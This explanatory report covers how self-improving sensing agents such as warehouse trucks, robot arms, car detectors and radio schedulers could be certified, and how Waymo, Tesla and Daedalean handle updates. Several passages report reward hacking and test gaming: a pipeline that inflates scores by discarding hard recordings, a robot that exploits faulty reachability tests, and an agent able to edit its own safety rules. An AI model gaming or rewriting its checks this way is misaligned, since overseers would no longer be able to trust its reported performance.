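# Certifying Sensing Agents That Improve Themselves

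## What is a self-improving sensing agent, and what would certifying one mean?

A self-improving sensing agent is a machine that measures the physical world, acts on what it finds, and uses the experience to make lasting changes to itself. Its sensors may be cameras on a delivery robot, radar on an aircraft or radio receivers searching for a free channel. Certification is a documented, independently checked judgement that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It normally applies to a system that will not change after approval, but a self-improving agent does change.

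### The runtime loop and the improvement loop

A sensing agent repeats a cycle of sensing, interpreting and acting, called its runtime loop. Unlike a thermometer, it chooses what to measure or do next. In *Active sensing as control over sensory acquisition*, Tummala and Hartmann (2026) sort these choices by what the agent controls. The agent can control its movement, as when a drone flies around a bird to see it from several sides, or the signal it emits, as when a radar sends out radio waves and reads the reflections. It can also adjust its movement or signal in response to what it has just measured, or concentrate its processing on one part of the scene. At the top level, it chooses among different ways of sensing, within whatever limits apply to it.

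Sensing and safety are hard to separate in such a loop. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a vehicle whose vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The sensible response is to slow down, move closer and, at night, turn up the headlights, which combines caution with more measurement.

The improvement loop is a slower cycle of gathering data from operation, proposing a change, testing it and installing it. A changed system that nobody has installed yet is a candidate version, and the rule that decides whether it replaces the current version is the acceptance test. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a survey of robots that run on large AI models, write one turn of this loop as an equation. In simplified notation:

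x′ = U(x, ξ); keep x′ only if J(x′) ≥ J(x)

Here x is the part of the agent that may change, ξ is the experience from recent tasks, and U is the improvement process that turns experience into an update. J is the agent's success rate on later tasks that were not used to produce the update.

Many of a sensing agent's adjustments are not part of its improvement loop. A camera that lengthens its exposure in a dark aisle and shortens it again outside is operating normally. But if the agent rewrites the rule that sets the camera's exposure, the change affects every later trip. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for AI assistants. Preparing one report is ordinary work, while correcting a preference that will govern all future reports changes the service itself. The purpose of the task determines which kind it is, regardless of who requested it.

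### What can change

Five parts of a sensing agent are open to lasting change:

- Sensor settings. The frequency of an ultrasound probe affects the depth and resolution of the image, so a scanner could learn a better default for the patients it usually sees.
- The choice of what to measure. Chong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving Electromagnetic Spectrum Agents*, simulate a radio system in which a receiver can either listen to the spectrum or handle a transmission, but cannot do both at once. Their agent can revise how often it spends a turn on listening.
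- Model weights, the numbers inside a model that training sets. A car that keeps meeting an unfamiliar type of vehicle could collect images of it and retrain its detector on them.
- The harness, which is the software around the model: its prompts, tools, memory and control logic. A robot might rewrite the routine that it follows after a failed grasp.
- The improvement process. An agent might replace the code that scores its training runs, or the checks that a candidate must pass.

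*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to the harness, which it calls the "scaffold", as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to weights. Such changes can still be harmful. Dong and colleagues count monitoring and safety rules as part of the harness, so an agent free to edit its harness could edit the rules that restrain it. Chong and colleagues kept their language model's weights fixed throughout, but the way their agent scheduled transmissions still changed. A locked model, meaning one whose parameters can change in service only through a new release, can therefore be part of a system that is not locked.

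### Four steps from a locked model to recursive self-improvement

Systems differ in how much of the improvement loop runs without people.

| Step | Who or what proposes a change | What decides whether it goes in |
|---|---|---|
| Locked model | Nobody, in normal service | The original approval; any new release is a fresh project |
| Offline retraining | Engineers, often using recordings from service | People, who review and release each version |
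| Automatic updates behind an acceptance test | The agent's own training pipeline | A test that people fixed in advance |
| Recursive self-improvement | A pipeline that earlier updates may have altered | A test that earlier updates may have altered too |

Recursive self-improvement is the narrowest of these categories. It requires changes to the process that produces or accepts later changes. Dong and colleagues consider it demonstrated only when the changed process produces a better next improvement than the unchanged process would have. Most of the work they review achieves self-improvement, but few of the systems make a recursive update.

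The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, divides this scale in the middle. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates "learned" AI, which is static in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in the operating environment. A designer of learned AI may record data in service and train a new version on it, but each version needs its own safety assurance. The FAA considers it impossible to qualify each version of learning AI, so the assurance has to address the learning itself. The agency treats how to do that as a research topic.

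An agent that updates itself once a week fits neither description neatly. Its versions are separate and countable, so an assessor could in principle examine every one, though in practice this depends largely on whether a proper examination takes less than a week. But no designer directly controls what each version contains, and the FAA defines learned AI by that control.

### What a certificate vouches for

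The company that designs a system applies for the certificate and carries the burden of proof. An independent body judges the application. For aircraft this is a government agency, and in other industries it is often an accredited assessor. Under FAA regulations, the designer must show that a system performs its intended function and that the design reduces the effects of any failure to an acceptable level. When software takes over a pilot's task, responsibility for that task shifts to the designer, not to the software. The FAA demands more when a failure could do more harm, using five hazard classes that range from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic".

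The underlying work follows a sequence that the National Academies set out. Engineers look for hazards, estimate how likely and how serious each one is, devise safeguards, write safety requirements and build the system. A separate team from those who wrote the requirements and built the system should then verify that it was built correctly and validate that it is the right system for its purpose. Monitoring continues for as long as the system is in use.

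The applicant sets out the results in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a driverless vehicle, the top claim might be that it stops for people. Claims about the sensors, the software and the brakes would support it, each with its own tests. A United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), and these also rely on a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's guide to the draft, says the safety case organises how a manufacturer shows that it has identified and mitigated the hazards and tested the system enough for its intended scope. The draft also requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service and report safety-relevant events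 to the authorities.

That intended scope is called the operational design domain, which is the set of stated conditions, such as place, weather and speed, to which the approval applies. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, place its definition at the centre of the method that the European Union's aviation regulator is developing for AI. The system also has to recognise when it has left the domain. The National Academies describe a hypothetical driver-assistance system that may run only on freeways, by day and in good weather. It needs some way to detect fog and failing light, and if that detector was trained on data, it will make mistakes too.

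### Three assumptions behind an ordinary certificate

The issuer of an ordinary certificate assumes that the certified item stays fixed, that the developer knows what data went into it, and that a written description covers its conditions of use.

The most obvious need is for a fixed item. An assessor tests one version, and if a different version is in service, the results don't describe it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists retraining, data refreshes and new tools among the changes that can invalidate static evidence. Even a well-meant update may be unsafe. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) points to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses abilities it had learned earlier, and concludes that without guarantees in advance, developers of safety-critical models must evaluate the whole model again after every update. Changing one component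 can also affect others. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that in machines that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, a new prediction model can invalidate the uncertainty margins that engineers worked out for the old one. However, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) allows that an updated component may need only a local re-check if it keeps its agreed interface.

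Knowing the data matters more for a learned component than for conventional software, which has a written functional specification. The National Academies observe that a learned component's training examples are its specification, so a developer who does not know what is in them cannot say what the component is supposed to do. The labels matter as much as the images, because a detector can get worse if an annotator omits or misplaces the box around a pedestrian.

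An assessor can use the written conditions of use to infer from test results how a system will perform in service. Drift, which is any change over time in the surroundings, the sensors or the relation between measurements and what they mean, weakens that inference. A medical imaging system trained at a university hospital can make more errors at a veterans' hospital, because cases that were rare in training are common there. New things also appear inside the approved domain, and the National Academies conclude that systems in such open settings need an outer loop of data collection and retraining.

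So certification suits a system that stays fixed, but changing conditions require one that adapts. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) should be continual. It grants that engineers can test a fixed policy exhaustively, but holds that such a policy will either degrade unsafely or need human intervention, and that both carry risks. This is a good argument against leaving a model alone for years, but a weaker one for automatic updates, since people can also retrain a model offline and examine each release, though more slowly.

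Certifying a locked model isn't a solved problem either. The FAA regards its existing software guidance as inadequate for learned components, because nobody can trace thousands of network weights back to written requirements. The US government report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) still finds uncertainty about how to certify such components with confidence.

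### A fleet of warehouse trucks

As a running example, suppose a company operates 200 driverless trucks in its warehouses, and each truck uses cameras and radar to stop for people. Together the trucks encounter people 100,000 times a day. The safety requirement allows at most one miss per million encounters, where a miss means that a truck fails to stop for somebody in its path, whether or not anyone gets hurt. At exactly that rate, the fleet would miss someone about every ten days. Every week the fleet retrains its detection model on its own recordings, and the new version goes out to the trucks if it passes an acceptance test. An independent assessor examined the first version, its training data and a description of the warehouses.

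The trouble starts with self-collected data. The trucks' deployed system decides where to drive and what to record, and it also writes most of the labels. A label that comes from a model, rather than from a person or an independent measurement, is a pseudo-label. If the detector misses a worker crouching behind a pallet, the recording enters the training set labelled as an empty aisle, and next week's model learns from the mistake. Radar may catch some of these cases, but only where it does not fail together with the camera. The trucks' behaviour also affects what is recorded, since a version that brakes earlier will collect fewer close encounters. The developer therefore no longer has the knowledge of the data that was assumed when the certificate was issued.

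Training a candidate on these recordings makes the problem worse. If the examples are the specification, then every week the fleet receives a new specification that no one has read. The certified item is still intact at this point, because the candidate has not left the computer where it was trained.

An acceptance test built from recent recordings checks a new version against what the fleet happened to see, not against the written conditions of use. A careful developer keeps back a held-out set, which is test data that play no part in training or in the choice between versions. But if that set comes from the same week's recordings as the training data, it carries the same wrong labels, and the crouching worker goes unnoticed again. It also covers only the places and people that the trucks encountered that week. Suppose the company then opens a cold store where staff wear hooded coats and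 the lenses fog up. Neither last week's recordings nor the assessor's description of the warehouses covers these conditions.

A single success rate can also hide worse performance in some conditions. A candidate may stop for more people in the aisles and fewer at the loading doors, and still score higher overall. Chong and colleagues guard against this in their radio system by rejecting any candidate that loses more than one percentage point of critical deliveries in any tested condition. That margin may suit packet scheduling, but it is too large for the trucks, because one percentage point is ten thousand times their permitted miss rate.

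Installing an update changes the item that was certified. The certificate describes version one, and after a year the trucks may be running version fifty-three. A fault in a new version would reach all 200 trucks at once, which is a reason to follow *Towards Safe World Models* in releasing updates gradually and keeping an earlier version to return to. But a gradual release complicates the paperwork, because for some days the fleet consists of two different items.

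Certifying this fleet could mean examining every version before release, which would turn its automatic updates back into offline retraining. Or it could mean judging the improvement loop: how the trucks select and label recordings, who holds the test data, what the acceptance test requires and how the fleet returns to an earlier version. A regulator might do this through a pre-approved change plan, which describes future changes and the tests they must pass. The safety case could also rely on a part that retraining never changes, such as a runtime shield, a separate component that blocks or replaces actions judged unsafe while the system runs. On a truck, this might be a simple brake triggered by radar. There is little direct evidence that automatic re-certification works for the kind of continuously updated systems that *Towards Safe World Models* covers.

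Judging the loop makes sense only if the loop stays fixed. Suppose the pipeline also learns which recordings to keep and begins discarding blurred and ambiguous ones from both the training data and the held-out set. Test scores would rise without any improvement in the trucks' perception, and the fleet would have moved from automatic updates to recursive self-improvement.

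## What can research prototypes do today?

Several prototypes now complete full improvement cycles without a person writing the change, and most then score better on fresh tests. The prototypes include a radio scheduler, a camera-based object detector for cars and a robot arm. Almost all of this work uses simulators or recorded data. The prototypes differ most in how they decide whether to keep a change.

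### A radio scheduler with 864 possible versions

The spectrum agent of Chong and colleagues schedules radio traffic in a simulator with 24 terminals, six shared channels and two receivers. The simulator divides time into short slots. The agent works from old information, because each terminal reports its waiting packets only every six slots and 15% of the reports get lost. Critical packets expire after six slots, so the main measure is critical delivery, the share of critical packets that arrive in time.

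Partway through each stage of operation, the agent may change itself. A language model, Qwen3-32B, receives the latest performance figures, the current settings and notes from earlier rounds, then proposes up to three candidate versions. It only chooses values for six settings, such as how often to listen to the spectrum and how to correct an outdated report, and writes no code. The settings allow 864 combinations. The simulator then runs each candidate against the current version under comparable traffic. A candidate replaces the current version only if it raises average critical delivery on the validation runs, does not lower an overall service score, and keeps losses in any single condition within the limit of one percentage point. The language model updates its notes whatever the outcome.

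After six rounds, critical delivery on fresh traffic not used in the selection had risen from 64.81% to 70.44%. The share of transmissions wasted on empty queues fell from 39.5% to 10.3%. Most of the delivery gain came where reports were stale (65.02% to 74.27%). Delivery rose by only two points where acknowledgements of past transmissions also arrived late. When the smaller Qwen3-8B proposed the changes, delivery in that harder condition ended 0.22 points below that of an agent that never changed.

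The acceptance test allows such losses. It compares each candidate with the current version rather than the original, so one condition could lose up to a point with every accepted change as long as the average did not fall.

The short list of settings is attractive to an assessor. People defined all 864 versions before the agent started, so somebody could test every one in advance and the agent could never leave the tested set. The short list also makes the result less impressive as machine ingenuity. Chong and colleagues compare their agents with an unchanged one, but not with a plain search through all the combinations, and they ran each language model only twice.

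### A detector that orders its own training data

In *DriveDreamer-RSI*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026) improve a model that finds vehicles, people and other objects in images from a car's six cameras. The experiments use recorded street scenes from the public nuScenes collection, 700 for training and 150 for validation, rather than live driving.

Each round starts with an exam. The detector processes the validation scenes, and the system picks the 75 on which it did worst, noting up to four weak object types in each. For every one of these scenes it retrieves 16 training clips with a similar layout and similar vehicle motion. An agent built on a GPT-6 model then edits the clips, for example by adding a motorcycle or making it rain. A video generator turns the edited first frame into a labelled video, and the detector trains on the real data plus all the synthetic videos so far. In lightly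 simplified notation, round t is:

S(t) = G(F(t); M(t))

θ(t+1) = U(θ(t), D, S(t))

M(t+1) = R(M(t), T(t), P(t))

F is the list of weaknesses, M is the agent's memory, and G is the process that builds the synthetic videos S. U trains the detector, whose weights are θ, on the real data D and the synthetic videos. R revises the memory using the record of edits T and the test results P from each way of editing. The third line makes the system recursive, because the advice stored in M changes how the agent builds the next round's training data.

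These equations include no acceptance test for the detector, so whatever training produces becomes the next version. Only the individual edits are checked, before training. An inserted object must fit the geometry of the scene, and the pixels where it should appear must have changed. These checks matter because the labels are pseudo-labels, written by the system that made the picture. If an insertion failed unnoticed, the detector would learn from a label for an object, such as a pedestrian, that isn't in the picture. In a variant where the agent planned all its edits in advance and got no feedback, 117 of 1,248 attempted insertions changed nothing in the target area and still went through.

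Yao and colleagues report the result as mean average precision (mAP). A detector gives each box it draws a confidence score. Accepting boxes with lower scores raises recall, the share of objects found, but usually lowers precision, the share of accepted boxes that are correct. Average precision is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over the object types, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The nuScenes version also averages over several limits on how far a box may be from the object's true position.

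The detector scored 39.82 mAP when trained on real data alone and 41.89 when synthetic copies of the whole training set were added without any targeting. With three rounds of targeted generation, it scored 45.98, a reported gain of 4.09 points over the untargeted copies, using about half as many synthetic frames. Scores improved for bicycles, motorcycles and construction vehicles, the rarest types in the training data. But mAP averages over object types and confidence levels, so it can rise while a car that uses one fixed confidence level misses more pedestrians than before.

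Another problem is that Yao and colleagues use the validation split both to choose the training targets and to measure the result. They never train on the validation images, which rules out the most direct form of leakage. But they use half of those scenes to decide what the next training set contains, and the memory stores validation scores as evidence of which edits work. The untargeted comparison had no such guidance, so part of the 4.09 points may reflect tuning to these 150 scenes. Testing on a third set of scenes, unused until the end, would show how much.

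### A robot arm that rewrites its own instructions

Yang and Xu (2026) built a much stricter test in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*. Their simulated six-joint arm rearranges objects on a table under a camera that records colour and depth. A language model with fixed weights controls the arm through nine simple tools, for tasks such as measuring the scene and moving the gripper tip. Only part of the text that the model reads can change. That part consists of rules, which give general advice and may not contain numbers, and facts about the robot, each of which must cite the measurement that its numbers came from.

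One cycle runs as follows:

1. The arm attempts 24 training tasks.
2. A second language model reads the failures, along with three successes that used few steps, and writes new rules and facts.
3. A program rejects text that breaks the format, and drops any fact whose numbers do not appear in the cited measurement.
4. The current version and the candidate each attempt the same 24 validation tasks three times, which makes 72 episodes apiece.
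5. The candidate replaces the current version if it completes at least three more episodes and is "no less safe", meaning that it has no more unsafe episodes. Any contact between the robot and the table counts as unsafe.

The repeats are needed because the arm's results are noisy. Yang and Xu ran the unchanged agent three times on 51 tasks. The totals hardly moved (30, 30 and 31 successes), yet 20 of the tasks changed outcome between runs. On average, a task's outcome differs between two identical runs about 26% of the time. Over 72 pairs, the difference between two equally good versions therefore has a standard deviation of √(72 × 0.26), or about 4.3 episodes, so a lead of three could easily arise by chance. Yang and Xu calculate that a candidate with no real effect passes about 28% of the time. They accept this because they base their claims on held-out tasks, which combine the arm's basic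 moves in sequences it never practised.

On 99 held-out episodes, the starting version succeeded 42 times, and the versions kept by five improvement runs succeeded between 60 and 84 times. The gain was large but narrow, because each task allowed only 14 requests to the language model and the starting version kept running out. The improved versions fit a whole pick-and-place into one request. With 20 requests allowed, the gain shrank to between 15 and 21 episodes for the three versions tested. When a different language model used one of the improved texts, successes fell from 21 to 13, so anyone who swaps the model would have to revalidate the text.

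The safety results are the most useful part for certification. The gripper touched the table in seven held-out episodes, all of them run by improved versions of the agent. The rear of one finger sits 12 millimetres below the gripper tip, but the tools report height only at the tip. In six of the seven episodes, the agent had moved the tip to 12 millimetres above the table. It could not record a fact about the finger because every fact has to cite a measurement and no tool measures the finger. The improved versions also had more chances to touch the table because they ran out of requests less often and so did more grasping.

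The "no less safe" condition allowed this because it counts only the failures that occur during validation. One improved version touched the table in 2 of 198 held-out episodes. At that rate, a version would complete 72 validation episodes without contact about half the time. Yang and Xu conclude that the clearance should be enforced in the software that moves the arm, where the improvement loop cannot change it, which amounts to a runtime shield.

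### Motion sensors and indoor radar

The same ideas work with very different sensors. *SenseAgent* (Zhao, Liu and Wang, 2026) recognises activities such as walking and cycling from the motion sensors in phones and wearables. A model trained on wrist data does badly when somebody wears the sensor on an ankle. The agent adapts without changing the model's weights. A language model chooses how to process the readings, for instance by realigning them with gravity, and proposes updates to a memory of recent data. A verifier can reject either kind of change.

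The gains are largest where the original model is weakest. On one dataset, with both the wearer and the sensor position new, the score rose from 0.19 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1 that balances false alarms against misses. On another, the gravity correction would have done harm in 98.1% of runs, and the verifier blocked it in 93.7%. But the verifier has no access to the true activities. Zhao and colleagues checked afterwards and found that the final output was at least as good as the unadapted model's in 100% of runs on the best dataset and 75.3% on the worst. The agent therefore did harm in about a quarter of runs on the worst dataset, despite the verifier.

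*RAGent* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recognises twelve activities with a small radar. Several language-model roles weigh the evidence by following a shared written procedure. Before deployment, another language model revises the procedure after reading successes and failures on a development set, and the system restores the best earlier version if a revision scores much worse. In a dataset of eight people and three rooms, accuracy on separate test recordings was 93.39%, against 88.24% without the revisions. The procedure does not change once the system is in service, so *RAGent* would be far easier to certify than the other prototypes.

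### What happens when every change goes in

*Scale and Selection* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares two rules for accepting revisions to a coding agent's harness. The agent controls a simulated robot arm through screenshots, and a second agent reads recordings of its attempts and revises the harness. Both agents are the same under each rule. The simpler rule accepts every revision. Under "champion-challenger" selection, a revision replaces the current version only if it completes more of a fixed set of cases.

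When every revision was kept, success on 100 training cases rose from 42% to 47% and then fell to 34% by the eighth round. With only five cases per round, it fell from 40% to zero within 20 rounds. Success fell because revisions that scored well by luck were kept, and every later revision built on them. With champion-challenger selection, which rejected 22 of 30 proposals, success on 100 held-out attempts at different tasks rose from 51% to 67%. Yang and Xu saw a similar collapse in a simplified version of their procedure that kept every change without validation. Its held-out successes fell from 42 to 24, even though its training score was still rising at one point during the decline.

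An acceptance test also needs enough cases. With ten cases per round, the final version in Wei and colleagues' experiment passed 70% of its training cases, the highest of any run, but only 54% of the held-out ones. With five, the training score doubled, but the final version scored four points below the starting version on held-out tasks. Each batch size had only one run, so the exact figures are uncertain. The general pattern is easy to believe, since with five cases one lucky attempt moves the score by 20 points.

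Few robot systems have a test this strict. Dong and colleagues list 29 systems that improve their own memory, tools or control logic, and record what each requires before it keeps a change.

| A change stays if | Systems | Of which recursive |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 8 | 0 |
| The code runs | 4 | 0 |
| The task succeeds or a target is reached | 4 | 1 |
| It repairs the failure that prompted it | 3 | 2 |
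| It scores higher on a development set | 5 | 3 |
| It scores higher and nothing else gets worse | 2 | 0 |
| Nothing else gets worse | 1 | 0 |
| Another measure (later outcomes, a fitness score) | 2 | 1 |

Twelve of the 29 would therefore keep a change that makes the robot worse, as long as the code runs. Only three check for regression, meaning the loss of something that worked before. This check is the closest to what an assessor needs. None of those three is among the seven systems that Dong and colleagues class as recursive because they change their own improvement process. Several of the eight systems with no condition only store notes about past tasks, though, and a bad note in a research robot does little harm.

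### Does the improvement process itself get better?

Dong and colleagues' definition of recursive self-improvement requires comparing the changed process with a frozen copy of the old one, using the same starting agent and the same budget. They found no such comparison for any system they reviewed. They also found no robot system that revises its training pipeline and then reuses the revised version on later tasks, which would be the most direct form of recursion.

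The three prototypes described first are not in their table, and each comes closer. Chong and colleagues took agents that had completed two rounds and ran two more rounds with and without the experience gathered so far, using the same number of candidates in both cases. With the larger language model, inherited notes and diagnostic rules raised critical delivery from 69.17% to 71.34%. With the smaller model, experience brought no average benefit (69.62% without it and 69.13% with it). Experience seems to help only if the model can use it, but two runs per model are too few to be sure.

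Yao and colleagues ran their second and third rounds with and without the revised editing advice, starting from the same detector. The detector gained 1.81 mAP points with the advice and 0.93 without it, so the recursive part contributed 0.88 points on the validation scenes. Most of the system's total gain came from choosing good targets.

Yang and Xu went furthest by letting a language model rewrite the instructions that tell the proposer how to learn from failures. In a first attempt, the model filled them with tips for handling this particular arm, and none of the rewrites did well enough to be kept. Yang and Xu then barred any mention of the robot's tools, parts or movements, and one rewrite passed. To check it, they fixed the criteria in advance and ran the old and new instructions three times each from the original agent. The new instructions produced an improved agent in all three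 runs and the old ones in only one. The advantage is clear when the episodes are pooled, but with three runs on each side, a difference that large could still be chance (p = 0.15 on one held-out set and 0.10 on the other). The new instructions also failed the safety criterion, with two table contacts against none.

Simulations now provide good evidence that agents can improve themselves under a fixed process, but there is little evidence that the process can improve itself. This is fairly convenient for certification, because present results suggest that a developer could freeze the improvement process and lose little performance, and an assessor would then have something stable to examine.

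### Rare failures, long runs and independent assessment

Failures are common in these experiments. Even after its improvement, the spectrum agent still delivers almost 30% of critical packets late or not at all, and Wei and colleagues' arm fails a third of its held-out attempts. Failures this common are useful for research because a few dozen trials can reveal a change in their rate. The warehouse trucks may miss one person in a million encounters, and no experiment here has enough trials to estimate a rate that low.

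Most of the runs are also short, at three rounds for the car detector, six for the spectrum agent and 30 for Wei and colleagues' arm. The exception is the run in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026), where a simulated household robot went through 123 rounds over several weeks. Coding agents wrote the robot's skills and installed new perception models, and every change had to pass physical tests in the simulator. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. When the robot could not see the jars, the agents worked out that it needed to look around and got a search skill working. Changes kept passing their tests throughout the run, but the robot never completed the fridge task.

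Wang blames the set-up around the agents more than the agents. The perception models could find shelves but could not tell which was the top one. Because long tasks mostly failed early, the agents got little evidence for improving the later steps. The tests were also faulty. For much of the run, the test software treated every point within a fixed distance of the arm's base as reachable. The robot learned to park exactly at that distance, within a millimetre in hundreds of cases, and then could not grasp anything. About two dozen changes were accepted because they fixed recorded failures that the agent had already seen. People repaired the test software and its surroundings 113 times, roughly twice for every change to the robot that the tests accepted. This was a single run, and Wang switched the agents to a newer language model partway through, so it doesn't show how often such loops stall.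 But it does show that a system can pass many tests without making progress on the task.

Even those weeks did not amount to the kind of long operation that matters for a certificate. The simulator kept starting from the same few scenes, and the fridge attempts were identical for more than a dozen rounds. The simulation did not include dirty lenses or moved furniture. Some of this research does use physical robots. Wang describes ENPIRE, a system whose coding agents reached near-perfect success on delicate real-world tasks, but Dong and colleagues note that it revises its training within one task at a time.

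The developers also ran and scored their own tests. Yang and Xu were unusually strict. They hid the held-out tasks from the improvement procedure and wrote down the criteria for their final comparison beforehand, but they acknowledge that they designed the last version of the procedure after seeing one held-out result. Public benchmarks such as nuScenes fix the test scenes, but a developer can still adjust a method after seeing the score. Wei and colleagues submitted a robot policy trained on their loop's recordings to a public leaderboard whose maintainers verify entries. This outside check covers only average success on 50 kitchen tasks. A certifier would also want a separate team to look for hazards, such as a finger that hangs 12 millimetres below the point the sensors report.

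## What do shipped products do instead?

Companies that sell or operate sensing products collect data from the field continuously, but they don't let the products learn on their own. They train each new model centrally, people approve it, and the model then stays the same until the next release. Waymo does this with its driverless taxis, Tesla with driver-assistance software that a person must supervise, and the Swiss company Daedalean with a camera system that alerts pilots to other aircraft. The parts around a locked model, such as Waymo's maps, can change more often.

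### From a taxi ride to a new release

Car engineers call this kind of improvement loop a data flywheel. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, describe how developers send errors found in service back for relabelling before they retrain the model. Waymo's taxis sense the road with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describe the path from their recordings to new software:

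1. An AI model called the Critic goes through the driving logs and flags poor driving. Riders and local communities also report problems.
2. Automatic labelling software categorises the relevant recordings. Waymo then generates a better way of handling each flagged event, and these corrected versions become training data.
3. Waymo trains large "teacher" models, which are too big to run in a car, and uses them to train smaller "student" models that do fit.
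4. The new software drives in a simulator, where other traffic reacts to it, and the Critic checks that the fault has gone.
5. If the company's safety review finds no unreasonable risk, the software goes out to the fleet.

Waymo used to rely on recordings of good human drivers, but its driverless cars have now covered far more miles than those recordings. Most of its raw data therefore comes from its own driverless cars, and other models produce most of the labels. The driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same AI model. Waymo warns that without a discerning Critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". Their common origin makes that more likely, because the Critic may miss the same problems as the software it reviews.

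### Who approves a release

Many people take part in Waymo's decision on a release, and they use no formula, whereas the prototypes compare scores. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Waymo staff, lists twelve criteria for a release. Some concern the driving itself, such as predicted collisions per million miles compared with human drivers, obedience to road rules, and behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists. Others concern the engineering work, such as whether engineers have finished analysing the hazards.

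Each criterion has an owner, who writes a report on the proposed release. A committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation based on the reports, and a Safety Board decides. The board can attach conditions, such as excluding dense fog from the operational design domain, capping the fleet's total mileage, dividing that mileage between cities or spreading the rollout over time. Afterwards, a field safety team monitors the fleet and can suspend all or part of the service.

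People have to weigh the criteria because, according to Favarò and colleagues, combining the risks from so many different sources into one number "is not currently achievable". No criterion outranks the others, although a single event has blocked an entire deployment in the past. The paper leaves out the numerical targets, so an outsider could not repeat the judgement. Waymo separates the people who write the safety case from those who run the tests, but both groups work for Waymo.

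The reviewers also count data from earlier releases if the behaviour the data cover is still relevant to the new one. This means that each release doesn't have to start again from zero miles, but the reviewers have to know which behaviours a change has not affected.

A second safeguard, a separate validation layer in the car, checks every path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that fail. This layer is a runtime shield, but unlike the simple fixed brake imagined for the warehouse trucks, it is based on AI and uses reinforcement learning.

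### What changes between releases

Each approval covers one specified configuration of hardware and software, so the driving model is locked in the sense used here, but the maps can still change. Waymo says an AI-driven mapping system keeps them "continuously updated", and the driving software treats them as another input, much like a memory. A map update can therefore change how every taxi drives down a street. This is the closest any of these products comes to automatic self-improvement, though the maps record the roads and not how to drive on them.

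Waymo also changes its operating limits between releases. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles after a taxi failed to stop fully at a flooded stretch of high-speed road, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. Waymo had not finished a software remedy. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, records that Waymo instead tightened the weather limits and updated the maps, and that every affected vehicle had those changes by 20 April 2026.

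### Tesla's supervised software

Tesla has far more cars on the road, and their owners drive them or supervise the driving. In AIwire (2023), Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy described how the company combines clips from different cars into one reconstruction of a place, including its lanes, kerbs and crossings. Software then uses the reconstruction to produce training labels. According to Tesla's *AI & Robotics*, a full build of its driving networks takes 70,000 hours of processor time, so no car could do this itself overnight.

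In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them once they are in use. Tesla can therefore send out an update without prior approval (Electrek, 2026). In Europe, authorities must approve the system before it is used on public roads. In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved a version of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) that differs from the American one.

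RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes an examination that took more than 18 months and included over 1,000 test runs by the RDW itself, as well as checks on how Tesla had collected and analysed its data. An agent that updated itself every week would have gone through about 78 versions in that time. The RDW also made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly. By June, nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands with no "relevant incidents". That is encouraging, but a clean record over that distance would still occur about one time in twenty if the true rate were one incident per eight million kilometres.

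Tesla's own evidence covers much more driving but is harder to interpret. Its *Article 39*, the company's case for an exemption from European driver-assistance rules, reports nearly two billion miles driven with the software in 2025. Depending on the type of road, major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent than in Teslas driven by a person with active safety features. But Tesla acknowledges that this fleet-wide comparison cannot adjust for traffic density, weather or time of day. Drivers choose when to switch the software on, and if they prefer to use it on easy trips, it will look safer than it is.

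The comparison also measures the driver and the software together. Tesla credits the low collision rates partly to the driver's ability to take over, so the rates can't be used to estimate how often the model would have crashed alone. A year's total also combines all the software versions the cars ran that year. An assessor evaluating one version would have to find its share of the miles, which shrinks as updates become more frequent.

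An update can also fall short of fixing the problem it is meant to solve. In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating how Tesla's software copes with poor visibility. It counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, before moving to the more detailed stage required before it can seek a recall. In March 2026 the investigation covered 3.2 million cars (Chakraborty, 2026). Tesla had developed an update to deal with poor visibility, but CBT News reports that it might have prevented only three of the nine crashes.

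### A locked detector for small aircraft

Daedalean's PilotEye uses cameras and a neural network to find other aircraft, including gliders that carry no electronic locator. It adds to existing traffic warnings, and the pilot decides what to do. Bas Gouverneur told Vertical, an aviation magazine, that the company collects data, trains the algorithm, verifies it on a separate dataset and locks it before it goes into the aircraft. The developers can later improve the algorithm with more data and load the result as a periodic update.

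Of these products, PilotEye is the furthest from a self-improving agent, because its data do not come from customers. When asked whether the company would use its users' recordings, Gouverneur said it was "not there yet" but might consider it.

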